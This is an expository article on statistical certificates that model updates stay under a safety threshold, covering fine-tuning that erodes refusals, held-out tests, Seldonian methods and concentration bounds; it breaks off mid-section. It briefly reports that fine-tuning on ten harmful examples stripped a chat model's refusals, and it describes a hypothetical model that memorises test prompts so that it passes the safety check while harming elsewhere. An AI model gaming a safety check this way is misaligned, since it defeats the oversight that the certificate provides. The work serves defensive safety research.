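# Finite-Sample Guarantees That Model Updates Stay Within a Safety Threshold

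## Model updates, safety thresholds and held-out tests

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, a long list of numbers set during training. A large language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt, has billions of them. After the initial training, developers usually change the parameters, either by fine-tuning the model (continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from a field such as medicine or law) or by editing the parameters directly. An update is the change from the old parameters, θ, to the new ones, θ′.

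An update can change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. A model that used to refuse to help with a crime may stop refusing after it has learned to answer questions about loans. The developer can test for this, but any test uses a limited number of examples, and a bad model can look good on a lucky sample. A finite-sample guarantee uses the test result on N examples to make a statement about the model's average behaviour, and limits the probability that the statement is false.

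### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that later training can easily undo this. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Then they fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers with no harmful intent. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

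Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same weakness. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data from up to five domains, 16 combinations in all, and measured how often each model refused across seven safety benchmarks. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. The group separately trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on a medical examination dropped only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen little change. These are single runs from a company laboratory,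 and they count refusals as a stand-in for harm.

Safety erosion is common but not inevitable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models through five passes over each of several benign datasets. Harm generally rose during the first two passes and eased afterwards. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started out rather harmful, had become safer. Only the smallest model got worse on average.

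Researchers do not agree on why fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points to the content of the data. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model twice on the same questions, once with human answers and once with answers the model had written. The model's own answers reduced safety much less, so the mechanics of fine-tuning alone cannot account for most of the loss. Developers cannot predict from these findings what a given update will do, which is the practical reason for testing each one.

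### Loss, threshold and confidence

A safety test scores the model on each example with a safety loss, written φ, where lower means safer. For a chat model, the simplest loss is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one minus the model's accuracy on an earlier task, so "safe" in its experiments means that the model has not forgotten that task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, trained on people's judgements of which of two replies is more harmful.

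The expected loss is the average of φ over the whole distribution of examples, that is, over everything the model might meet, each case weighted by how likely it is. With a loss of 0 or 1 it is simply the probability that the next prompt brings a harmful reply. Where a model picks its words partly at random, as chat models usually do, the expectation covers that randomness too. Nobody can observe the expected loss, because nobody can run the model on everything. What a developer can observe is the average over N examples:

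φ̂ = (1/N) × [φ(θ′, x₁, y₁) + … + φ(θ′, x_N, y_N)]

Here each x is an input and each y is its correct answer, if it has one. The safety threshold, δ, is the highest expected loss that counts as safe. Someone has to set δ by deciding how much harm is tolerable, because statistical methods can't be used to derive it.

The observed average varies even when nothing of substance has changed. Fraser and colleagues put the same 440 unsafe requests to the same fine-tuned model five times and got different harm rates, because the model's replies are partly random. They also repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other arbitrary choices. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a harm score of 0.73 and another 0.82, with the same data and settings. Part of that gap is measurement noise, which a guarantee can account for. The rest is a real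 difference between the models, because a new seed produces a new θ′, and a certificate for one θ′ does not apply to another.

To reason from φ̂ to the expected loss, the developer needs examples that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the distribution the guarantee is about and no draw influences another. A thousand prompts made by rewording ten originals a hundred times each are not independent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the i.i.d. requirement also rules out picking the prompts that look most revealing, however sensible that seems. The examples must also form a held-out set, which means that no one has used them to produce whatever is being tested. If a developer adjusts a model until it does well on certain prompts, its score on those prompts is no longer evidence of how it does on the rest.

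Even a perfect held-out set can give a misleading result by chance. The failure probability, β, is the largest chance of certifying an unsafe update that the developer will accept. The certificate is the statement that the expected loss is at most δ, and its confidence is 1 − β. Chittepu and colleagues similarly guarantee that the chance of their method returning an unsafe model is no greater than a limit the user sets. They write δ for that limit, which is β here, and τ for the threshold, which is δ here.

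The confidence level refers to the random draw of the held-out set, before anyone has seen the results. With β = 0.05, an unsafe update has at most a 5% chance of being certified. This does not mean that 95% of certified updates are safe, because if a developer submitted only unsafe models, every certificate would be false, even though few would be issued.

### The δ-safe update mechanism

So far safety has been a property of one finished update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define it for the whole procedure that makes updates. They call any such procedure an update mechanism, M, whether it is ordinary training on new examples or training on human preferences. M takes the current parameters θ and a new dataset D′, and it returns the change to be made. The mechanism is δ-safe if

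for every dataset D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

E is the expectation over the original distribution of examples, on which the model must stay safe. The new data D′ affect this expectation only through the change they cause in the model.

A δ-safe mechanism must stay under the threshold for every dataset, including those designed as attacks. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, to raise the share of worst-scoring replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. Such a strong property is attractive because it holds in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention that the US Food and Drug Administration allows makers to plan model updates if they can show beforehand that the updates will be safe. They also note that full re-evaluation after each change is often too slow, too expensive, or impossible because the old data are unavailable.

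The definition requires the starting model θ to be safe, provided that the update mechanism leaves θ unchanged when it has no data. The dataset D′ may be empty, in which case the mechanism returns θ, so the inequality has to hold at θ. A mechanism that always replaced θ with another model already known to be safe would satisfy the definition even if θ were unsafe. Fine-tuning does not work like that, so for ordinary purposes the definition is about preserving safety that the model already has.

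The other consequence is that if θ is safe, a mechanism that never changes the model is δ-safe, though useless. The difficulty is allowing the model to change as much as possible without crossing δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region of safe parameters in advance and keep every update inside it. A developer can also test each proposed update separately and keep the old model when the test fails.

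The definition does not include the failure probability β because it uses the true expected loss, which no one can compute. β enters only when a developer estimates that loss from a finite sample. A held-out test of one finished θ′ is also narrower than the definition, since it covers only that θ′.

### Twenty harmful replies in a thousand

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a chat model and will accept a harm rate of at most 5%, so δ = 0.05. The developer will also accept a 5% chance of wrongly certifying that the model meets this limit, so β = 0.05. The developer draws 1,000 held-out prompts, collects one reply to each, and finds 20 harmful replies, which gives an observed harm rate of 0.02.

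How strongly an observed rate of 2% supports a true rate below 5% depends on N, the number of prompts. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a thousand prompts would produce about 50 harmful replies, so seeing only 20 is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. One harmful reply in 50 prompts is also 2%, but it is hardly any evidence, because a model with a true rate of 5% would do that well or better in about 28% of such tests.

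The developer adds a margin to the observed average to get an upper confidence bound, which the true expected loss exceeds with probability at most β. The update is certified if this bound is at most 0.05. Since the observed average is 0.02, the margin can be at most 0.03. Whether 1,000 prompts are enough for a margin that small depends on the inequality used to compute it. The classic choices are Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's.

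A test with a single example shows what happens without a margin. Suppose the true harm rate is 30%, six times the threshold, and the developer tries one prompt. The reply will be harmless with probability 0.7. If it is, the observed average is 0, which is below 0.05, and a rule based only on the average would certify the model. The rule would wrongly certify this model 70% of the time, although the developer had allowed for 5%. For a model just over the threshold, it would be wrong almost 95% of the time. At β = 0.05, one harmless reply shows only that the true rate is no more than 95%, which is too weak to be useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues similarly warn that a single test point with no correction could make a very large region of parameters look safe, and the guarantee would be trivial.

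Testing on more examples reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 5.1%, the observed average is still at or below 5% almost half the time. Exceeding the threshold by so little may not matter much in practice, but a procedure that certifies such a model this often does not provide 95% confidence.

### Single outputs and the new task

A certificate bounds the model's expected loss, but people easily mistake it for a guarantee that every output is safe. In the running example, the developer has already seen 20 harmful replies. An expected loss of 2% means 20,000 harmful replies per million prompts on average, and a certificate at δ = 0.05 allows for 50,000. When the loss is graded instead of 0 or 1, the average can also hide how bad the worst cases are. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on a benign dataset and scored the toxicity of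 its replies to requests for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was fairly low, around 0.3, but some replies were highly toxic.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the updated model performs well on its new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately exclude new-task performance from their definition, because no mechanism could guarantee good results on a dataset that an adversary may have chosen. When Seth and colleagues compared methods for repairing fine-tuned models, one method, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school mathematics problems to zero. They noticed the failure only because they measured ability as well as refusals.

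Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Such replies give no harmful help and should pass a safety test, but Llama Guard, the study's automatic judge, marked many of them as unsafe. A certificate based on its scores would have reflected the judge's errors as much as the model's behavior.

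## How a held-out test accepts or rejects an update

The acceptance test turns the upper confidence bound into a decision about which model to use. The developer chooses δ, β and a formula for the bound before seeing any results, and then follows four steps:

1. Divide the available examples at random into a candidate set, D_c, and a test set, D_s.
2. Use D_c, and any other data except D_s, to produce one updated model, the candidate θ_c.
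3. Run θ_c on the N examples in D_s and compute U, the observed average loss plus the margin.
4. If U ≤ δ, adopt θ_c. Otherwise keep the old model.

In the running example, D_s is the set of 1,000 held-out prompts. The examples being split all come from the distribution on which the model must stay safe. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on medical consultations may not need any of them for training, and can then put them all in D_s. The split matters when the developer needs these examples for both training and testing, such as when training the model to avoid harm on prompts from the same source as the test.

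Keeping the old model after an update fails its test is safe only if the old model is safe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from programs that improve through successive edits. Each generation involved a choice between the current program and two proposed edits, and in 25 of 432 choices none of the three passed all 24 checks. The current program had unauthorised effects in 14 of those 25 cases and was wrong in some other way in the other 11. Going back to the original program gave a correct one every time. The 14 cases come from only three lines of descent, so they show that the problem can occur but are weak evidence of how often it does. A developer can avoid it by falling back on a version that has passed its own test.

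### From policy improvement to the Seldonian framework

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used this test in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The method proposes a new policy only if a held-out test shows, with a confidence the user sets, that the policy performs at least as well as a chosen baseline. One fifth of the data goes in the candidate set and four fifths in the test set. The test uses a lower confidence bound because performance must stay above a floor, but the logic is the same as for an upper bound on a quantity that must stay below a ceiling.

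Their data came from the old policy, so they had to reweight past outcomes to estimate how the new policy would perform. The developer of a chat model has an easier job because they can run the candidate on the held-out prompts.

They tested the method on a small grid puzzle, a standard control problem called Mountain Car, and advertising data from a large company. With β = 0.05, the method never wrongly accepted a policy in the puzzle or the advertising problem, and it did so less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car. These results come from a version that tested repeatedly and reused earlier test data, which the proof below does not cover.

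Four years later Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure. They called their approach the Seldonian framework, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. It requires a learning algorithm a, given random data D, to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β

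The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a positive value means the behaviour is unacceptable. For an update with a safety threshold δ, g is the expected loss minus δ.

The Seldonian inequality restricts what the algorithm returns over repeated draws of the data, not any single model. Thomas and colleagues chose this form to avoid problems with two alternatives. The first would require a given model to be safe with high probability, but a given model is either safe or unsafe, so that probability is always 0 or 1. The second would let the algorithm return any model that there is good reason, based on the data, to believe is safe. An algorithm that searches through many models can then find one that looks safe by luck, and the chance of returning an unsafe model can be as high as β times the number of models.

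The same authors tested the framework on two problems. In the first, they predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from entrance examinations. Three standard methods tended to predict too high for men and too low for women, while the Seldonian versions kept the gap in average error within 0.05, with about 95% confidence. In the second, they adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, on the condition that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never broke this condition, whereas a standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. When the Seldonian algorithm had too little data to be confident, it kept the initial policy. It began to improve on that policy with one to five months of data.

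### Why an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most β

Write L(θ) for the true expected loss of a model θ. A valid upper confidence bound has the property that, for any model chosen without looking at D_s,

Pr(L(θ) > U(θ, D_s)) ≤ β

where the probability is over the random draw of D_s. The proof needs nothing else about the bound, so it works with any of the standard inequalities.

Suppose that the candidate is unsafe, which means L(θ_c) > δ. The developer adopts it only if U(θ_c, D_s) ≤ δ. If both are true, then

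U(θ_c, D_s) ≤ δ < L(θ_c)

and the true loss is above its own upper confidence bound. That happens with probability at most β, so the developer adopts an unsafe candidate with probability at most β.

The proof uses the candidate's independence from the test data when it applies the first inequality to θ_c. The candidate is random because it depends on D_c and on arbitrary choices in training. But if D_s had no influence on it, D_s is still a fresh random sample once the candidate is known, so the inequality holds for whichever candidate training produced. Averaging over all the candidates that training might have produced leaves the limit at β.

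The proof requires the model to be independent of D_s, so the bound U is not guaranteed to hold for a model built using D_s. For example, a model that has memorised the 1,000 test prompts could refuse all of them and give a harmful reply to everything else. Its observed harm rate would be 0, so it would pass, but its true harm rate would be close to 1.

Choosing between candidates after testing them is a milder version of the same mistake. Thomas and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that if a developer tests two policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, the chance of an error can double from β to 2β. They avoid this by choosing one candidate before using the test data. The limit of β also applies only to a single test, and it rises to kβ over k tests. Thomas (2017) noted this when correcting the paper's original figure in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML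 2015*.

A developer who wants to compare several candidates can divide β among them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with predictions that guide clinical decisions, fixes its list of candidates before any test results are seen and gives every test an equal share of the allowed error. With three candidates and two tests for each, β = 0.05 leaves about 0.0083 per test. The developer can then pick any candidate that passes, including the most useful one. Adding a candidate after seeing the others fail would need a new argument, because the test results would have influenced the list.

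### How many adopted updates are unsafe

β is not the share of adopted updates that are unsafe. That share also depends on how many of the proposed updates were unsafe to begin with.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 proposed updates, each on its own fresh test set, and 900 of them are unsafe. If the unsafe ones pass at the full 5%, the developer adopts 45 of them. If 60% of the 100 safe ones pass, the developer adopts 60 of those. Of the 105 adopted updates, 45 are unsafe, or about 43%.

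The guarantee has held throughout. The developer adopted 5% of the unsafe updates, as β allows, and made 45 errors in 1,000 tests, which is 4.5%. If 900 of the proposals had been safe and 100 unsafe, with the same pass rates, the developer would have adopted 540 safe updates and 5 unsafe ones, and fewer than 1% of the adopted updates would be unsafe. In general the unsafe share is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·w)

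where p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, a is the rate at which unsafe proposals pass (at most β), and w is the rate at which safe ones pass.

The 43% figure is a bad case, because an unsafe update has close to a 5% chance of passing only if it is very near the threshold. When the loss is 0 or 1, the developer can calculate this chance from the exact distribution of the number of harmful replies. At δ = 0.05 and β = 0.05, a model passes if it gives at most 38 harmful replies in 1,000. A model with a true harm rate just over 5% passes about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% passes about 0.1% of the time. For 45 of the 900 unsafe updates to pass, nearly all 900 would have to be only slightly worse than the developer allows.

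The developer can lower β by making the test stricter, but this also rejects more safe updates. Producing better candidates reduces p without changing the test.

### Rejecting a safe update

A useful test must stop unsafe updates and also pass safe ones reasonably often. The test's power is its chance of passing a safe update. Power depends on how many examples the test uses and how far the update's true loss is below δ.

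The table shows the power of the exact test for a model whose true harm rate is 2%, again with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.05.

| Held-out prompts | Most harmful replies that still pass | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 250 | 6 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 38 | over 99.9% |

With fewer than 59 prompts, no model can pass, because a model with a true rate of 5% would be too likely to get a perfect score. Even with 1,000 prompts, the test can reject a safe model. A model with a true rate of 3% passes about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4%, which is still safe by the developer's standard, passes only about 41% of the time.

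The choice of bound also affects how much data the test needs to accept an update. In Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues found in 2015 that with 50 recorded runs their most cautious bound never led to a change of policy. With 900 runs it did, and with 5,000 it led to an optimal policy. Bounds that rely on approximations needed fewer runs, but their error rate might exceed β.

When the training and test sets are split from the same pool of examples, a larger test set reduces the margin but leaves fewer examples for finding a good candidate. In the 2015 experiments, a search on a small candidate set tended to find a policy that looked excellent on those few runs and then failed the test. It helped to limit how far the new policy could move from the old one, with the limit set by cross-validation within the candidate set. The method could then improve the policy with the cautious bound after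 400 runs instead of 900.

Training must also bring the candidate's loss somewhat below the threshold. If training stops as soon as the observed loss reaches δ, the true loss is probably near δ as well, and a model whose true loss is exactly δ passes with probability at most β. A developer can avoid this by adding a margin to the observed loss during training and requiring the total to stay below δ. In one of their algorithms, Thomas and colleagues predict the margin that the final test will add, given the size of D_s, and use double that margin in training.

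The proof does not use the pessimistic constraint, and the guarantee holds however badly the candidate was chosen. The constraint is meant to raise the candidate's chance of passing, but it may reduce performance by ruling out safe models that are more useful than the one selected. The test can certify a model but cannot improve one it rejects. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing one that someone else trained.

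### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian approach to language models in June 2025. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn a high reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used one model to score how helpful a reply is and a second, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. It trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost at or below zero. It had no held-out test, so it could not guarantee that the finished model met this limit.

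The cost model, trained on people's comparisons, gives a number C(x, y) to a reply y to a prompt x. It estimates the probability that people will pick y⁺ over y⁻ as the more harmful reply by

σ(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two costs enters this formula, so training does not fix a natural zero, and a cost threshold of −4 does not correspond to any particular rate of harmful replies. The certificate covers the average score from this model, whatever errors the model makes.

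During training, the method requires

average cost + K × s ≤ δ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, which measures how much they vary from reply to reply. The factor K is

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_N/√N

B is the number of replies in a training batch, and N is the number of examples in the later test. The factors t_B and t_N come from Student's t-distribution, and both are close to 1.28 at β = 0.1. The multipliers 4 and 2 are settings that the researchers found to balance safety and helpfulness well. The method enforces the constraint through a penalty that grows while the model violates the constraint, so training alone cannot ensure that the finished model complies.

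The safety test then runs the candidate on held-out prompts and accepts it if

average cost + t_N × s/√N ≤ δ

If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and leaves the decision to the developer, who may go back to the base model. The proof is the one given above, but it also assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

With the researchers' 4,000 test examples, the test adds a margin of about 0.02 standard deviations. The training constraint is far stricter. Their reported settings suggest a batch of 128 replies, which makes K about 0.5, so a candidate that satisfies the constraint has an average cost about half a standard deviation below the threshold. Such a candidate should pass the test almost every time.

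The researchers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, and compared the results with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. Their method gave fewer harmful replies, as scored by the cost model. They also had a GPT-4 model compare replies to 100 new prompts. For Llama, it chose their method's reply as more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, and rated the rest as ties. The split on harmlessness was 46 to 29, a gap that two equally harmless models would produce by chance about 6% of the time. Results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar, at 57 to 29 on helpfulness and 49 to 33 on harmlessness.

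In another experiment with Llama, the researchers varied the threshold, with lower values being stricter. They used 72,000 training examples, reserved 4,000 for the safety test, and checked on a large separate dataset whether each method's model had an average cost below the threshold.

| Cost threshold | Safe RLHF | High-Confidence Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe |
| −4 | safe | safe |
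| −7 | safe | safe |
| −9 | unsafe | safe |
| −12 | unsafe | safe |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that each entry comes from a single trial, so the table cannot show how often either method fails. The results are consistent with the pessimistic constraint working as intended, since the two methods differ only at the strictest thresholds.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, at a threshold of 0 and with β = 0.1. Each time they resampled a new training set of 1,000 examples from the same pool. None of the 30 runs returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs would be (1 − r)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.095, so the result supports a failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. This is just under the 10% target, and with 28 runs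 the upper limit would have been above 10%. The runs are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because their training sets came from one pool.

All 30 candidates in the High-Confidence Safe RLHF experiment passed the safety test, so the experiment provides less evidence about the test than about the training. Without the test, the 30 runs would have returned the same models. In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the algorithm rejected new policies when data were scarce. A check of the rejection step in High-Confidence Safe RLHF would test candidates whose average cost is slightly above the threshold, where a false certificate is most likely, and count how many pass.

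## Chebyshev, Hoeffding and tighter bounds for losses of limited range

The margin that an acceptance test needs depends on what the developer knows about the loss. There are separate formulas for a known range and a known standard deviation, and a better one for a loss that is always 0 or 1. In the running example, with 20 harmful replies in 1,000, these formulas give upper bounds between 0.029 and 0.091, so the choice of formula decides whether the developer can certify the model at δ = 0.05.

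Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives the classic bounds from Markov's inequality. If a random quantity X is never negative, then for any c > 0

Pr(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c

For example, a nonnegative quantity that averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise those occasions alone would push the average above 1. Markov's inequality is of little use when applied directly to the observed loss, because the bound doesn't improve as N grows. The stronger bounds come from applying it to a function of the error L − φ̂, where L is the true expected loss and φ̂ is the observed average. Positive errors are the dangerous ones, because they make the model look safer than it is.

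### Chebyshev's margin

Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's to the square of the error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one example, so that σ² is its variance. The variances of independent losses add up, so the sum of N losses has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The average φ̂ therefore has variance σ²/N, which is also the mean of (L − φ̂)². Markov's inequality then gives

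Pr(|L − φ̂| ≥ ε) = Pr((L − φ̂)² ≥ ε²) ≤ σ²/(Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives the margin

ε = σ/√(Nβ)

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from this margin.

This formula also protects against errors in the harmless direction, where the model looks worse than it is. Cantelli's inequality is a one-sided version that avoids the waste. The trick is to add a constant t ≥ 0 to the error before squaring it. If L − φ̂ is at least ε, then (L − φ̂ + t)² is at least (ε + t)², and the mean of that square is σ²/N + t². Markov's inequality gives

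Pr(L − φ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ (σ²/N + t²)/(ε + t)²

This holds for every t, and t = σ²/(Nε) makes the right-hand side smallest:

Pr(L − φ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(σ² + Nε²)

Setting this equal to β gives the one-sided margin

ε = σ√((1 − β)/(Nβ))

At β = 0.05, the one-sided margin is only 2.5% smaller than Chebyshev's, even though it covers errors in only one direction. Replacing β by 2β in Chebyshev's formula would cut the margin by 29%, but that is valid only if errors in the two directions are equally likely, which the developer usually doesn't know.

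Both margins require a finite variance and a known upper bound on σ, but not a limited range. If the developer knows only σ, the margins cannot be much smaller. For instance, a loss might be nearly constant but take a very large negative value −M with probability β/N on each example. With probability close to β, one such value appears in the test and lowers the average by about M/N. The standard deviation of this loss is about M√(β/N), so M/N is almost exactly σ/√(Nβ). Chebyshev's margin has to be wide enough to cover such cases.

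A limited range rules such values out. If every loss lies between a and b, then σ is at most (b − a)/2, a maximum reached when half of the losses are at each end. For a loss of 0 or 1, the range alone gives σ ≤ 0.5. In the running example, Chebyshev's margin is 0.5/√(1,000 × 0.05) ≈ 0.071 and the upper bound is 0.091. Cantelli's version gives 0.089. Both exceed the threshold of 0.05, so the developer cannot certify the model with either bound.

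### Hoeffding's margin

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range more effectively, by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error. For any λ > 0, the error is at least ε exactly when e^(λN(L − φ̂)) is at least e^(λNε), so

Pr(L − φ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λNε) × E[e^(λN(L − φ̂))]

N(L − φ̂) is the sum of the N differences L − φᵢ, where φᵢ is the loss on example i. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent losses the mean of the product is the product of the means. Each of these means satisfies Hoeffding's lemma:

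E[e^(λ(L − φᵢ))] ≤ e^(λ²(b − a)²/8)

The lemma holds because an exponential curve bends upwards, so between a and b it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only raise the mean, and the mean of the line depends only on L. The worst case is therefore a loss that takes only the values a and b. For such a loss, the logarithm of the mean is at most λ²/2 times the largest possible variance, (b − a)²/4.

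Putting the N factors together gives

Pr(L − φ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λNε + Nλ²(b − a)²/8)

The best choice is λ = 4ε/(b − a)², which does not depend on the data, and it turns the right-hand side into exp(−2Nε²/(b − a)²). Setting that equal to β gives the margin

ε = (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

For the running example this is √(2.996/2,000) ≈ 0.039. The upper bound is 0.059, and the developer still has to reject the update.

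Hoeffding's margin requires a range fixed in advance, not one taken from the smallest and largest losses observed in the test. Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's margin could replace Student's t in their safety test, but their cost scores would then need such a range. Hoeffding's bound also requires the losses to be independent. Chebyshev's requires only that they be uncorrelated, but no bound of this kind holds when the losses are strongly dependent. If one coin flip decided the result on all 1,000 prompts, the average loss would always be 0 or 1, never near its expected value of one half.

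Seldin notes that the margin stays valid when the developer draws examples at random without replacement from a finite pool, even though the draws are then not independent. A developer who samples 1,000 prompts this way from a fixed log of a million can use the margin to certify the average loss over that log.

### When each margin is smaller

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that Hoeffding's inequality can tighten the Chebyshev bound when the loss has a limited range. Whether it does depends on σ. Dividing one margin by the other cancels N and shows that Chebyshev's is smaller exactly when

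σ/(b − a) < √(β ln(1/β)/2)

If the developer knows only the range and has to assume σ = (b − a)/2, this would require β ln(1/β) to exceed 0.5. Its largest possible value is 1/e, about 0.37, so Hoeffding's margin is always smaller. (Cantelli's version with σ = (b − a)/2 does beat Hoeffding's once β exceeds about 0.28, but hardly anyone would want a certificate with so little confidence.)

Chebyshev can give a smaller margin than Hoeffding if the developer knows that σ is small. At β = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.27, so Chebyshev's margin is smaller for any σ below 0.27(b − a). For a loss of 0 or 1, that means a harm rate below about 8%, which covers most models anyone would want to certify. At a harm rate of 2%, σ is 0.14, Chebyshev's margin is 0.020 and the upper bound is 0.040, so the model would pass.

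Chebyshev's advantage disappears as β shrinks, because its margin grows like 1/√β while Hoeffding's grows only like √ln(1/β). Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies Chebyshev's margin by 7.1 and Hoeffding's by 1.5. The crossing point falls from 0.27 at β = 0.05 to 0.15 at β = 0.01 and 0.06 at β = 0.001.

A developer who knows both σ and the range can usually do better than either. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a form of Bennett's inequality for losses between 0 and 1, with the margin

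σ√(2 ln(1/β)/N) + ln(1/β)/(3N)

With σ = 0.14, this gives an upper bound of 0.032. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, it is tighter than Chebyshev's bound unless σ is below about 0.016. Chebyshev's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't require the losses to have a limited range.

### Why the sample variance is not enough

Developers rarely know σ, and replacing it in Chebyshev's formula with the standard deviation s of the test losses does not give a certificate. The proof requires an upper bound on σ, and s can by chance be far below σ. In the running example s is also 0.14, but the resulting value of 0.040 is not a certificate for this reason.

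The failure is easiest to see when the sample contains no harmful replies. All the losses are then 0, so s, the margin and the supposed upper bound are also 0. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% gets through 1,000 prompts without a harmful reply about 37% of the time, and the developer would then conclude, with a claimed confidence of 95%, that it never does harm. A low average and a low sample variance tend to occur together, so the margin shrinks on the samples where the developer needs it most. The central limit theorem gives a different justification for using s, but its guarantee is only approximate.

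One repair is to allow for the error in s. Maurer and Pontil prove that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β,

σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/β)/(N − 1))

The developer can use part of the allowed error, β = 0.05, for this statement and the rest for Chebyshev's inequality. An equal split gives σ ≤ 0.226 and an upper bound of 0.065 on the harm rate, which is worse than Hoeffding's. Using only a tenth of β for the standard deviation lowers the bound to 0.056, which is still above the threshold.

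For a loss of 0 or 1 there is a neater way, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the true harm rate. Nobody can know σ for such a loss without knowing p or 1 − p, so the "known" σ of 0.14 was always hypothetical. But the developer can try each possible p with its own variance and keep those that satisfy

(p − φ̂)² ≤ p(1 − p)/(Nβ)

The largest p that remains is a valid upper bound. On the running example it is 0.051, which is tighter than Hoeffding's 0.059 and requires no extra knowledge, but is still slightly too high to certify the update.

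### Exact bounds for yes/no losses

The same idea works better with exact probabilities. When the loss is 0 or 1 and the examples are i.i.d., the number of harmful replies follows a binomial distribution, which a computer can evaluate directly. Given x harmful replies in N, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate p at which a result this good would have probability exactly β:

Pr(at most x harmful replies in N, if the true rate is p) = β

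A count this low would be even less likely at higher rates. The bound falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability under β. This happens with probability at most β, so the guarantee holds without approximation.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, compute this bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, the number that a beta-distributed quantity stays below with probability 1 − β:

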